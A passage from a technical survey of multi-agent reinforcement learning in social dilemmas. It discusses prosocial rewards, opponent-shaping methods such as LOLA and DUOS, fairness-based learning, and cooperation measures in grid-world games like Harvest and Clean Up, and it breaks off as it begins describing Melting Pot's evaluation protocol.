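Agents trained for 200,000 episodes on the first two games, 500,000 on Escalation and 380,000 on Pong, where they learned from screen pixels. Nobody calculated full solutions for these games, but the safe and risky policies were clear from the design. The broad pattern held in all four games, with higher risk leading to less coordination and prosocial rewards leading to more.

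A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, an agent moving at random often comes across mature plants, so it easily learns to wait if its partner waits. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the agent being chased by the stag is likely to bump into it while its partner is elsewhere, so it learns to keep away. When the researchers made the stag run from the agents, the agents never learned to hunt, even with fairly large penalties for being gored, because they almost never reached it together by chance. This exploration problem is almost entirely absent from small games, since a random player in the matrix Stag Hunt hunts half the time.

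### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosociality can backfire outside Stag Hunts. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are again −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector and −3 for the player who cooperated. A selfish player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

An agent with α = 0.5 again averages the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at −1 and defecting at −1.5. Against a defector, the values are −1.5 and −2. It therefore always cooperates, as does any agent with α above 1/3. A selfish partner learns to defect, which leaves the prosocial agent with −3, compared with −2 if it had also defected. The pair's total is still higher, at −3 rather than −4.

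The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ in the partner's best reply to cooperation. A selfish partner who expects you to hunt in the Stag Hunt wants to hunt too, but one who expects you to cooperate regardless in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants to defect. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise using a selfish reward even in the Stag Hunt if the partner is too slow to adapt.

Repeating the game makes conditional cooperation possible. The best-known conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation earns −1 per round, while permanent defection earns 0 in the first round and −2 in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.96, the weighted average for permanent defection is −1.92 per round, so a selfish player that knew its partner was playing tit-for-tat would cooperate.

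In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built reciprocity by hand into agents for larger games. The agents begin by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation, and try to return to cooperation afterwards. Others have asked whether a learner could arrive at reciprocity through self-interest.

### Opponent shaping

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. An ordinary learner asks how to change its policy to earn more against its partner's current policy. A LOLA agent asks how to change it to earn more *after* the partner has taken one learning step in response. The update for agent 1 is

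change in θ₁ = δ·∇₁V₁ + δη·(∇₂V₁)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns, θ₁ is the list of numbers that defines agent 1's policy, and δ and η are step sizes. ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to agent 1's and agent 2's policies. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return would change if agent 2 changed its policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. If agent 1 cooperates only after agent 2 has cooperated, agent 2 gets a higher return by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate more, which benefits agent 1.

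In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that remembers only the last round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues could calculate returns exactly from these probabilities. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary learners. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, the ordinary learners again averaged −1.98 and the LOLA agents averaged −1.17.

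A separate set of runs paired different kinds of learners. Two ordinary learners got −1.99 each. When an ordinary learner was paired with a LOLA agent, both did better, with −1.54 for the ordinary learner and −1.28 for the LOLA agent. Two LOLA agents did better still, with −1.04 each. An agent designed to anticipate LOLA's update gained nothing by it, and both sides did slightly worse than two LOLA agents. Every agent in these tests pursued only its own reward, so they can't be used to judge whether shaping works better than adding the partner's reward to one's own.

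LOLA also started with an informational advantage, because it had access to its partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA without this advantage in the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with access to the parameters and about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

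Later methods address LOLA's assumptions. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner and that it need not adapt to being shaped itself. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping as a blend of LOLA and a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes these methods from a second family, which includes M-FOS and SHAPER. Methods in this second family treat a partner's whole course of learning as one long game and learn by trial and error how to influence it, so they can plan more than one learning step ahead.

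Advantage Alignment replaces the look-ahead with a change to the advantage of each action. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for agent i:

new Aᵢ = Aᵢ + βγ · Σ (discounted sum of i's past advantages) · Aⱼ

The sum runs over the other agents j, γ is the discount factor and β is a weight. The formula favours actions that benefit the others if recent play has gone better than expected for agent i, and actions that hurt them if it has gone worse. Suppose agent i's past advantages sum to 2, an action's advantage for its one partner is 0.5, and βγ is 0.5. The action then gets a bonus of 0.5, or a penalty of 0.5 if the past advantages sum to −2 instead. The formula is easy to add to PPO and works with more than two agents.

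*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent tournament of these methods. Its method, DUOS, trains a network to output policy updates that maximise an agent's return over a whole course of learning. Once trained, the network uses only the agent's own payoff table and observations from play. The tournament compared DUOS with M-FOS, SHAPER, ordinary learners and, in some of the games, other methods, across four matrix games and the Coin Game. In each matrix game, every pairing played 128 courses of learning, each with 50 matches of 20 rounds.

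DUOS ranked first overall, with an average normalised score of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for SHAPER, 0.61 for M-FOS and 0.39 for the ordinary learner. It had the highest average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma despite earning less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because a player earns more from mutual cooperation (3 each) than from beating its opponent 2.10 to 1.30.

DUOS got the top score even though, by the end of training, it cooperated with an ordinary learner in only 16% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 93%. With a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated almost all the time. To check that DUOS was shaping its opponent, Lee and colleagues replayed each course of learning with DUOS using its final policy unchanged from the first match. The ordinary learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had come from the way DUOS kept changing its policy.

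In the Coin Game, by contrast, DUOS's learned update was practically the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning, yet DUOS still came third of five, so a good rank alone is not evidence of shaping. Rank also depends on which algorithms are compared. In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, DUOS came third with 1.52 per round, but when SHAPER was left out of the comparison, it came first with 1.81.

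The entrants also had different information and amounts of practice. M-FOS and the ordinary learner received the opponent's policy in the matrix games, and Reciprocator had 2,048 unscored practice matches before every update. Lee and colleagues left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because their versions of these methods failed to reproduce published results, so the tournament provides no evidence of how well either method works.

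In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) question whether cooperation needs special shaping rules. They trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent remembered all earlier rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which it was facing. Both training methods, one of which was ordinary reinforcement learning, led to cooperation.

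Weis and colleagues attribute cooperation to training with varied partners, which forces an agent to work out whom it is playing and adapt within the game. Adapting leaves the agent open to extortion, in which its partner gives it just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps the larger share. When Weis and colleagues froze one adaptive agent and trained a second against it, the second learned to extort the first. When they trained two such extorters together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners or were told at the start whom they were facing.

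So far this result covers only one small two-player game. But it changes how we should interpret ordinary learning's failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because much of that failure may come from training with a single partner. If only the prosocial learner trained with varied partners, we would wrongly attribute their effect to its learning rule.

### Selfish learning against fairness and efficiency

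*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) compares selfish learning with a rule that uses the partner's payoff directly. Both rules search by making small random changes to a strategy of five probabilities. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises the learner's own payoff. The other rule, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), mostly keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

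The main test of FMTL is a form of Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Over 100,000 runs, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation only about 6% of the time. When one of them used FMTL, most runs ended close to full cooperation. This happened even when both players began by always defecting. Their payoffs are then equal but low, so the FMTL player tries some cooperation. Once its conditional cooperation makes cooperating profitable for the selfish player, that player starts to cooperate too.

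FMTL needs both goals, a high total payoff and equality. A player that optimized only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it, much as with a fixed α in the one-shot game. A player that optimized only equality got equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness gave about the same results as pairing two selfish learners.

McAvoy and colleagues treated the choice of learning rule as a game and found that the better choice for a player depended on the number of learning steps before scoring. Whatever rule the partner used, selfish learning was better with fewer than about 20 steps, and FMTL was better after about 60. In between, the better choice was to match the partner's rule. A benchmark that stopped after 15 steps would therefore rank the two rules differently from one that stopped after 100.

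In some games, selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff but divide it unequally. FMTL makes the division fairer in these games without raising the average, so it has no payoff advantage that would help it spread through a population. In the Stag Hunt, even two FMTL players can get stuck at the worse equilibrium, because neither can raise the total alone. FMTL also needs to know the partner's payoffs. Both FMTL and selfish learning evaluate a proposed change against the partner's actual strategy, which a reinforcement learner would normally have to estimate from play.

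McAvoy and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer with a fixed strategy, either generous or extortionate. Full cooperation earned the human player the most against both strategies. Cooperation started at about 31% and rose to 85% against the generous strategy, but only to 33% against the extortionate one. If people learned purely selfishly, cooperation should have risen in both cases. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, which suggests that it came from a concern for fairness and not from difficulty working out which choices earned the most.

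### Negotiating a contract

A computer can still solve a slightly larger test by checking every possibility. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent values some clauses positively, adding up to +12, and the others negatively, adding up to −12. The agents take turns making offers, up to 30 in total, until one repeats the offer it has just received. A deal is optimal if both sides gain and neither could get more without the other getting less. The researchers searched all 64 possible contracts for the optimal deal with the highest joint score and found that a pair could average 1.40, where 1 stands for 12 points.

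A selfish agent's reward was its own score. A prosocial agent got its own score only if the deal was optimal, and −0.5 otherwise. Both kinds got −0.5 if the talks failed. The prosocial reward does not add in the partner's payoff, so among optimal deals it is still highest for the one that gives the agent the most.

Sunder and colleagues tested the agents on 30,000 negotiations, both with the partner they had trained with and with agents from other training runs:

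| Pair | Agreement | Optimal deals | Scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial, trained together | 96% | 82% | 0.65, 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Two selfish, trained together | 88% | 75% | 0.54, 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Selfish and prosocial, trained together | 92% | 87% | 0.73, 0.55 | 1.28 |
| Two prosocial, unfamiliar | 98% | 63% | 0.51, 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Two selfish, unfamiliar | 59% | 56% | 0.42, 0.48 | 0.90 |

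With familiar partners, selfish and prosocial pairs have similar joint scores, because one agent in the selfish pair learned to concede. Unfamiliar selfish agents often failed to reach a deal, and their joint score was below the 1.00 scored by a simple hand-written rule that proposes only the clauses both sides want. Unfamiliar prosocial agents nearly always agreed, but often on a poor contract. Two prosocial agents sometimes accepted a clause that was bad for both.

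The researchers then had 38 colleagues play three rounds against each agent. The two selfish agents scored 0.58 and 0.61, while their human opponents scored 0.44 and 0.39. The two prosocial agents scored 0.58 and 0.57, and their opponents 0.62 and 0.57. Selfishness therefore barely raised the agents' scores but substantially lowered their opponents' scores. The selfish agents look far better when measured by wins, beating their opponents in 61% and 68% of games, compared with 37% and 40% for the prosocial ones. The people also had a reason to care about wins, because they received a reward for every game in which they outscored the agent.

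## Grid-world social dilemmas

Grid worlds are simple video games in which agents walk around a two-dimensional map, collect things and sometimes fire beams at each other. In a matrix game, cooperating is a single move, so a learner only has to find out which move earns the most reward. In a grid world, agents, like people who share a fishery, must also learn how to cooperate through many small actions while seeing only part of what the others do. Nobody can work out the equilibria of these games by hand, so researchers have to run experiments to establish that a game is a social dilemma.

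### Gathering and Wolfpack

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two games for pairs of independent learners. In Gathering, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam at each other. Hits earn no reward, but an agent hit twice is temporarily removed from the game, which leaves all the apples to its rival. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are within it.

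After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents used the beam heavily when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the team reward or the radius was larger. They learned to do this in two ways, either meeting first and hunting as a pair, or having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other before catching it.

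To test whether these games are social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues treated the choice of a whole policy as if it were one move:

1. They trained some agents in conditions that favour cooperation and others in conditions that favour defection.
2. They labelled the first group cooperators and the second defectors. In Gathering, for example, defectors are the agents that fire often.
3. They drew pairs from the two groups, let them play, and averaged the returns for each kind of pair.

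This gives four numbers: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

- R > P
- R > S
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Most of the Gathering conditions that passed this test were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear motivate defection. The fear arises because a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the conditions.

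Gathering and Wolfpack can be represented by the same matrix game, but agents learn them differently. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attributed this to the harder skill in each game, which is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating the hunt in Wolfpack. Network size can therefore confound comparisons of learning rules, since a prosocial learner that also had the larger network could look better in Wolfpack and worse in Gathering because of its size alone.

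### Fear and greed among many players

With five players who each either cooperate or defect, a payoff matrix has 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues therefore base their definition on the Schelling diagram, which has just two curves. In the notation of Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, C(x) is the average return of a cooperator when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) is that of a defector in the same position. With N players, the game is a sequential social dilemma if

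- C(N−1) > D(0): all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects
- C(N−1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), or when x is large (greed), or both.

Here is an invented example with five players:

| Others who cooperate (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return C(x) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
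| Defector's return D(x) | 0 | 20 | 65 | 90 | 110 |

The first two conditions hold, since 85 is more than 0 and more than 10. There is greed, because a player whose four partners all cooperate gets 110 by defecting and 85 by cooperating. There is no fear, because a player whose four partners all defect gets 10 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

Comparing the two rows in each column gives the equilibrium, which has two cooperators and three defectors. Each cooperator plays with one other cooperator, and defecting would lower its payoff from 40 to 20. Each defector plays with two cooperators, and cooperating would lower its payoff from 65 to 60. No player gains by switching, although the group earns only 275 and would earn 425 if all five cooperated.

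*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the group's total must rise whenever any player switches to cooperation, whatever the others do. The invented game meets this definition, since its total rises from 0 to 90, 275, 360, 410 and 425 as the number of cooperators grows. A game in which cooperation helps only up to a point might not. For example, if three cleaners are enough to keep a river clean, a fourth full-time cleaner may only leave one fewer player to work in the orchard.

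### Commons Harvest and four measures of a group

In Commons Harvest, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby. A patch that has lost all its apples stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced a version in which agents can also fire a time-out beam that removes its target for 25 steps. They argue that no single number can track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, and they define four measures. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N in an episode of T steps, these are:

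- **Collective return** (or efficiency): the sum of all the returns, which they divide by T to get a rate per step.
- **Equality**: 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · ΣR), which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- **Sustainability**: the average step at which an agent collects its rewards, averaged over the agents.
- **Peace**: the average number of agents in play, meaning not in time-out. If 3 of 12 agents are in time-out at a typical moment, peace is 9.

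If five agents get 100 each, all the differences are zero and equality is 1. If one gets 420 and the other four get 20 each, the total is still 500, but equality falls to 0.36. The formula counts each pair twice, so the four gaps of 400 add up to 3,200. Dividing by 2 · 5 · 500 = 5,000 gives 0.64, which is subtracted from 1. If one agent took everything, equality would be 0.2, the lowest possible value for five agents with no negative returns. Equality is undefined when nobody earns anything, because the formula divides zero by zero.

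Sustainability scores also need careful interpretation because they ignore the size of the harvest. A group that eats steadily for 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that strips the map in the first 200 steps scores about 100, but a group that ate only one apple each, at step 900, would score 900.

Perolat and colleagues tracked these measures while a group of selfish Q-learners trained, and saw three phases. At first the agents acted at random, apples stayed plentiful, and the collective return was close to its peak. From about episode 900, the agents were so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. After about episode 1,500, they learned to use the beam on each other. The collective return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original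 levels, while peace steadily fell.

The apples lasted because some agents were always in time-out and could not eat them, not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues removed the time-out beam, the final policies were much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also describes the outcome as the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. A selfish group can therefore score well on both collective return and sustainability in this game, but the peace measure reveals that agents are being excluded.

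Exclusion can also make the group less equal. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the rest depleted most of the map. When all the agents had beams, inequality rose on maps where walls made a territory easy to defend. On more open maps, equality scores may not distinguish the algorithms. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports high equality in Harvest for every method it compared. The collective rewards of its two baselines, one of them inequity aversion, peaked early and then fell. The collective reward of its own method rose slowly to about the same level as those peaks, so a comparison that stopped when the baselines peaked would have favoured them.

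Games called Harvest have quite different rules, so scores from different versions are not comparable. When an empty spot has a single apple nearby, a new apple grows there with probability 0.01 per step in Perolat and colleagues' version, 0.005 in Hughes and colleagues' and 0.001 in SocialJax. The average wait is thus 100, 200 or 1,000 steps, if the neighbouring apple survives that long. The beam in Hughes and colleagues' version also reduces its target's reward instead of removing the target.

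### One episode of Clean Up

In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while a river elsewhere on the map is fairly clean. Agents get a reward of 1 per apple and nothing for cleaning. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a new patch of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40% of the river. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops at 40%. Each episode starts at about that level.

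In an example with five agents, the river has 100 tiles, 40 of them dirty, and the orchard has no apples. Agents A and B together clear one tile per step while C, D and E wait in the orchard. A new dirty tile appears every other step, so the number of dirty tiles falls by half a tile per step on average. After 40 steps, 20 tiles are dirty, apples grow at half their maximum rate, and C, D and E start eating. A and B have earned nothing so far, and they must keep clearing one tile every two steps to hold the river at this level.

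Suppose they walk to the orchard instead. Both immediately start earning rewards, so a selfish learner's update makes leaving the river more likely. The waste increases by half a tile per step, and about 40 steps later the apples stop growing for all five agents. By then A and B have each taken many other actions since deciding to leave, and most of the loss falls on the other agents. If B alone had left, A might have kept the apples growing for a while, and B would have earned even more.

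Agents also struggle to discover that cleaning makes apples grow. In the Melting Pot version used by Willis and colleagues, pollution can rise above 40%, so an agent may have to clean for many steps before any apples grow. For their first training runs with one agent, they capped pollution at 40% so that any cleaning would produce some apples. They also slowed the growth of pollution when few agents were playing, because one agent cannot keep up with the normal rate. If a group never cleans, its agents may therefore be selfish or may not have discovered that cleaning produces apples.

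### SocialJax's nine games

SocialJax, the suite in which Guo and colleagues compared six learning rules, includes both games, adapted from Melting Pot, along with several others. Each agent sees an 11 × 11 patch of the grid. For each game, the designers use the count of one behaviour as a sign of cooperation. The last column gives the motive for defecting that they found in the Schelling diagrams.

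| Game | What the agents do | What SocialJax counts | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Two agents get 1 for any coin, but taking one of the other's colour costs the other 2 | coins of the agent's own colour | fear |
| Harvest: Open | Agents share apple patches with no inner walls | apples left on the map | fear |
| Harvest: Closed | The patches are in two rooms, each with one entrance to defend | apples left on the map | fear |
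| Harvest: Partnership | Each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents | apples left on the map | fear |
| Clean Up | Agents eat apples that grow only while the river is fairly clean | river tiles cleaned | greed |
| Coop Mining | Iron pays 1 to a lone miner, and gold pays 8 to each of two to four agents who mine it together | gold mined | mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | Some mushrooms reward the eater, some everyone, and blue ones everyone except the eater | blue mushrooms eaten | fear |
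| Gift Refinement | A token is worth 1, and giving it away turns it into three, at most twice | tokens received | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents gather "cooperate" and "defect" resources, and the mix they carry sets the payoffs when they meet | "cooperate" resources gathered | mainly greed |

### How SocialJax checks that a game is a dilemma

To draw the diagrams, Guo and colleagues use agents trained with a common reward as cooperators and agents trained with individual rewards as defectors. They put different numbers of each into the same game, run 30 episodes, and plot each kind's average return against the number of cooperating co-players.

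In Harvest: Open, a single defector badly hurts everyone else because it eats the last apples in a patch. In Harvest: Closed, it takes more than one defector to do this, since a defector that has emptied one room has to find its way into the other. Clean Up needs at least three cooperators before any apples grow. Once enough agents cooperate, a defector gets more reward than a cooperator because it eats while the others clean.

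The method relies on the assumption that agents trained with a common reward cooperate, which is doubtful in Clean Up. Common reward produced a return of only 970 there, compared with 1,780 for a partial exchange of rewards, so the "cooperators" in the diagram are far from the best available. Willis and colleagues are more careful when estimating how much reward sharing a game needs. They train agents alone before gradually adding partners, and compare each level of sharing with the one that scored best.

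The defectors may be imperfect too. Agents trained with individual rewards had an average return of 0 in Clean Up, so they had almost no apples to practise on. If they had trained beside cleaners, they might have learned to exploit them better, and the temptation to defect would look larger.

A Schelling diagram describes the incentive to switch between two particular sets of policies, so it doesn't rule out a third policy that does better than both. The choice of policies seems to have affected the results for Coins. Guo and colleagues list it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has both greed and fear, but in their diagram an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator. One would expect greed from the rules, because an agent whose partner leaves its coins alone can take the partner's coins as well as its own. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the agents they used as defectors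 were not very good at defecting. Similarly, they list Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, where the only motive is fear, but their diagram shows mainly greed.

Other researchers create cooperators and defectors differently. Hughes and colleagues changed the game itself. In Harvest, they prevented cooperators from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the other agents a small group reward. *OpenSocialJax* used language-model agents, each told to care either about the group or only about its own score. Its version of Clean Up showed greed without fear, as in SocialJax, but its Harvest showed both motives, whereas SocialJax found only fear. The games differ in both their rules and their agents, so it is unclear which explains the different Harvest results.

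The effect of using the time-out beam also depends on the stage of training. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not. After 500 episodes, each additional non-user lowered every other agent's return. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not using the beam, each additional non-user raised the returns of the remaining users and lowered those of the other non-users. By then, an agent earned a higher return by using the beam however many others used it, although the group as a whole did best when seven agents did not use it.

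### Returns with individual, partly shared and common reward

Guo and colleagues then varied the amount of sharing with reward exchange. The ratio says how much a neighbour's apple counts in an agent's reward compared with its own, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (common reward). These are mean collective returns:

| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
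| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

In every game, individual reward gave the lowest return. The amount of sharing the agents needed ranged from a ratio of 0.25 in Coop Mining to full common reward in Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement.

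The Coins result agrees with a simple calculation. Taking the partner's coin gives an agent 1 and the partner −2, so an agent with ratio q values the act at 1 − 2q, which is positive when q is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. At exactly 0.5 the agent is indifferent to the coin itself, but the time it takes to fetch it should be enough to deter the agent from taking it. The return jumps from 93 at q = 0.25 to 162 at q = 0.5 and then hardly changes.

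In Clean Up, the return peaks at 0.5, where it is 1,780 ± 340, compared with 970 ± 90 for common reward. The difference is large, but whether it exceeds chance depends on the number of independent training runs. Using common reward as the only prosocial method in this game would underestimate the return that sharing can achieve by almost half.

Gift Refinement shows the opposite pattern, with 505 for common reward and 299 at a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is particularly strong there, but this explanation seems incomplete. An agent that keeps a token gets 1, while one that gives it away creates three tokens for its neighbour, which it values at 3q. Giving should be worth more than keeping whenever the ratio q is above a third, so agents at 0.5 and 0.75 already had a reason to give. Perhaps they found it hard to learn that a gift has to reach someone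 who will pass it on before spending it.

### The SVO sweep

Guo and colleagues also trained SVO agents with target angles from 0 degrees (everything for themselves) to 90 degrees (everything for the others). The collective returns were:

| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Harvest: Closed | 81 | 75 | 75 | 299 | 310 |
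| Harvest: Partnership | 77 | 72 | 72 | 226 | 234 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 23 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 |

The highest return is always at 90 degrees, but return does not rise steadily with the target angle. In the three Harvest games, a 45-degree target does slightly worse than a 0-degree one, and most of the gain comes between 45 and 67.5 degrees. In Clean Up, a 45-degree target achieves almost nothing. This makes sense under the rule, because an agent that cleans while others eat is at 90 degrees, with the others getting everything. A 90-degree target allows this, but a 45-degree target, which favours equal shares, penalises the agent for cleaning even though everyone's share depends on it.

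The sweep also favoured the altruistic end, because Guo and colleagues tuned the penalty weight at 90 degrees and kept it fixed for all the other angles. A 45-degree agent might have done better with a weight tuned for that angle.

The rise across the table does not mean that SVO beats ordinary learning everywhere. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, even the 90-degree agents got only 53, compared with 144 for individual reward in the reward-exchange test. But in Clean Up, their 1,411 is well above the 970 for common reward.

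### Counting cooperative acts

SocialJax counts particular acts as well as measuring returns, because returns measure how well a group did but not how it did so. In Coins, selfish pairs collected about 101 coins of their own colour. Each of these adds 1 to the pair's total, and each coin of the partner's colour subtracts 1, so their total of 39 implies that they also took about 62 coins of the partner's colour. That makes about 163 coins in all, almost as many as the 164 collected by pairs with a common reward. The selfish agents were just as good at finding coins, and scored less only because they took coins of the wrong colour.

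In Harvest, the number of apples left on the map can be a misleading measure of cooperation. Groups that preserve their patches have more apples left, but so do groups that stop eating. In Harvest: Open, altruistic agents (those with a 90-degree target) left about 38 apples and had a return of 255, while agents with a common reward left about 24 and had a return of 420. The altruistic agents were much more cooperative by this measure, yet they harvested about 40% less. A group that never picked an apple would have the highest possible count and a return of zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that altruistic agents may deliberately leave apples for others to pick.

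In Clean Up, agents with a common reward and agents with partial reward exchange cleaned almost the same number of tiles (110 and 107), but the second group's return was nearly twice as high. The count does not record who was eating, or how quickly, while the river was clean. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents with reward exchange gathered fewer cooperative resources than selfish agents (50 compared with 59) but had a much higher return. Payoffs there depend on the proportion of cooperative resources an agent carries, not the number, so an agent that gathers many resources of both kinds can have a high count and still defect.

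The number of agents doing the work is also an ambiguous measure. *OpenSocialJax* calculates the effective number of cleaners as 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning. The result is 5 if five agents clean equally, and 2 if two agents split all the cleaning equally. A fall from 5 to 2 could mean that three agents have started to free-ride, or that the group has sensibly divided its labour into cleaning and harvesting. To distinguish the two, the researchers also look at total cleaning and returns. Specialisation is the likelier explanation if neither falls, and free-riding is likelier if both do.

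## Tests with unfamiliar partners

In SocialJax's comparisons of rewards, the agents always played with partners they had trained with. In the contract negotiations, selfish agents reached a deal far less often with partners from other training runs, so results with familiar partners can be misleading.

One reason agents can do badly with unfamiliar partners is that they have learned different conventions. In a game called Pure Coordination, agents collect coloured resources and earn a reward when they meet another agent that has chosen the same colour. Every colour earns the same reward, so a group that has settled on red does well among its own members and badly among agents that have settled on blue.

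Agents also learn only about situations that come up in training. In Territory: Rooms, nine agents earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour, and they can also attack each other. If a group divides the map peacefully, its members get high returns but don't practise defending themselves. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained selfish agents that had an average return of 236 each in this game when they played with their training partners. When one of these agents played with eight aggressive strangers, it got 27. An agent trained against those same strangers got 273, so a high return was possible.

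### Melting Pot's protocol

Melting Pot is a collection of games and ready-made partners for testing agents with strangers. The 2021 version had 21 games and about 85 tests. The second version, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, has over 50 games and over 250 tests. Each test follows one equation:

substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the physical game world, meaning the map, the objects and the rules. The background population consists of pre-trained players, and the agents under test are the focal population. A full evaluation goes as follows:

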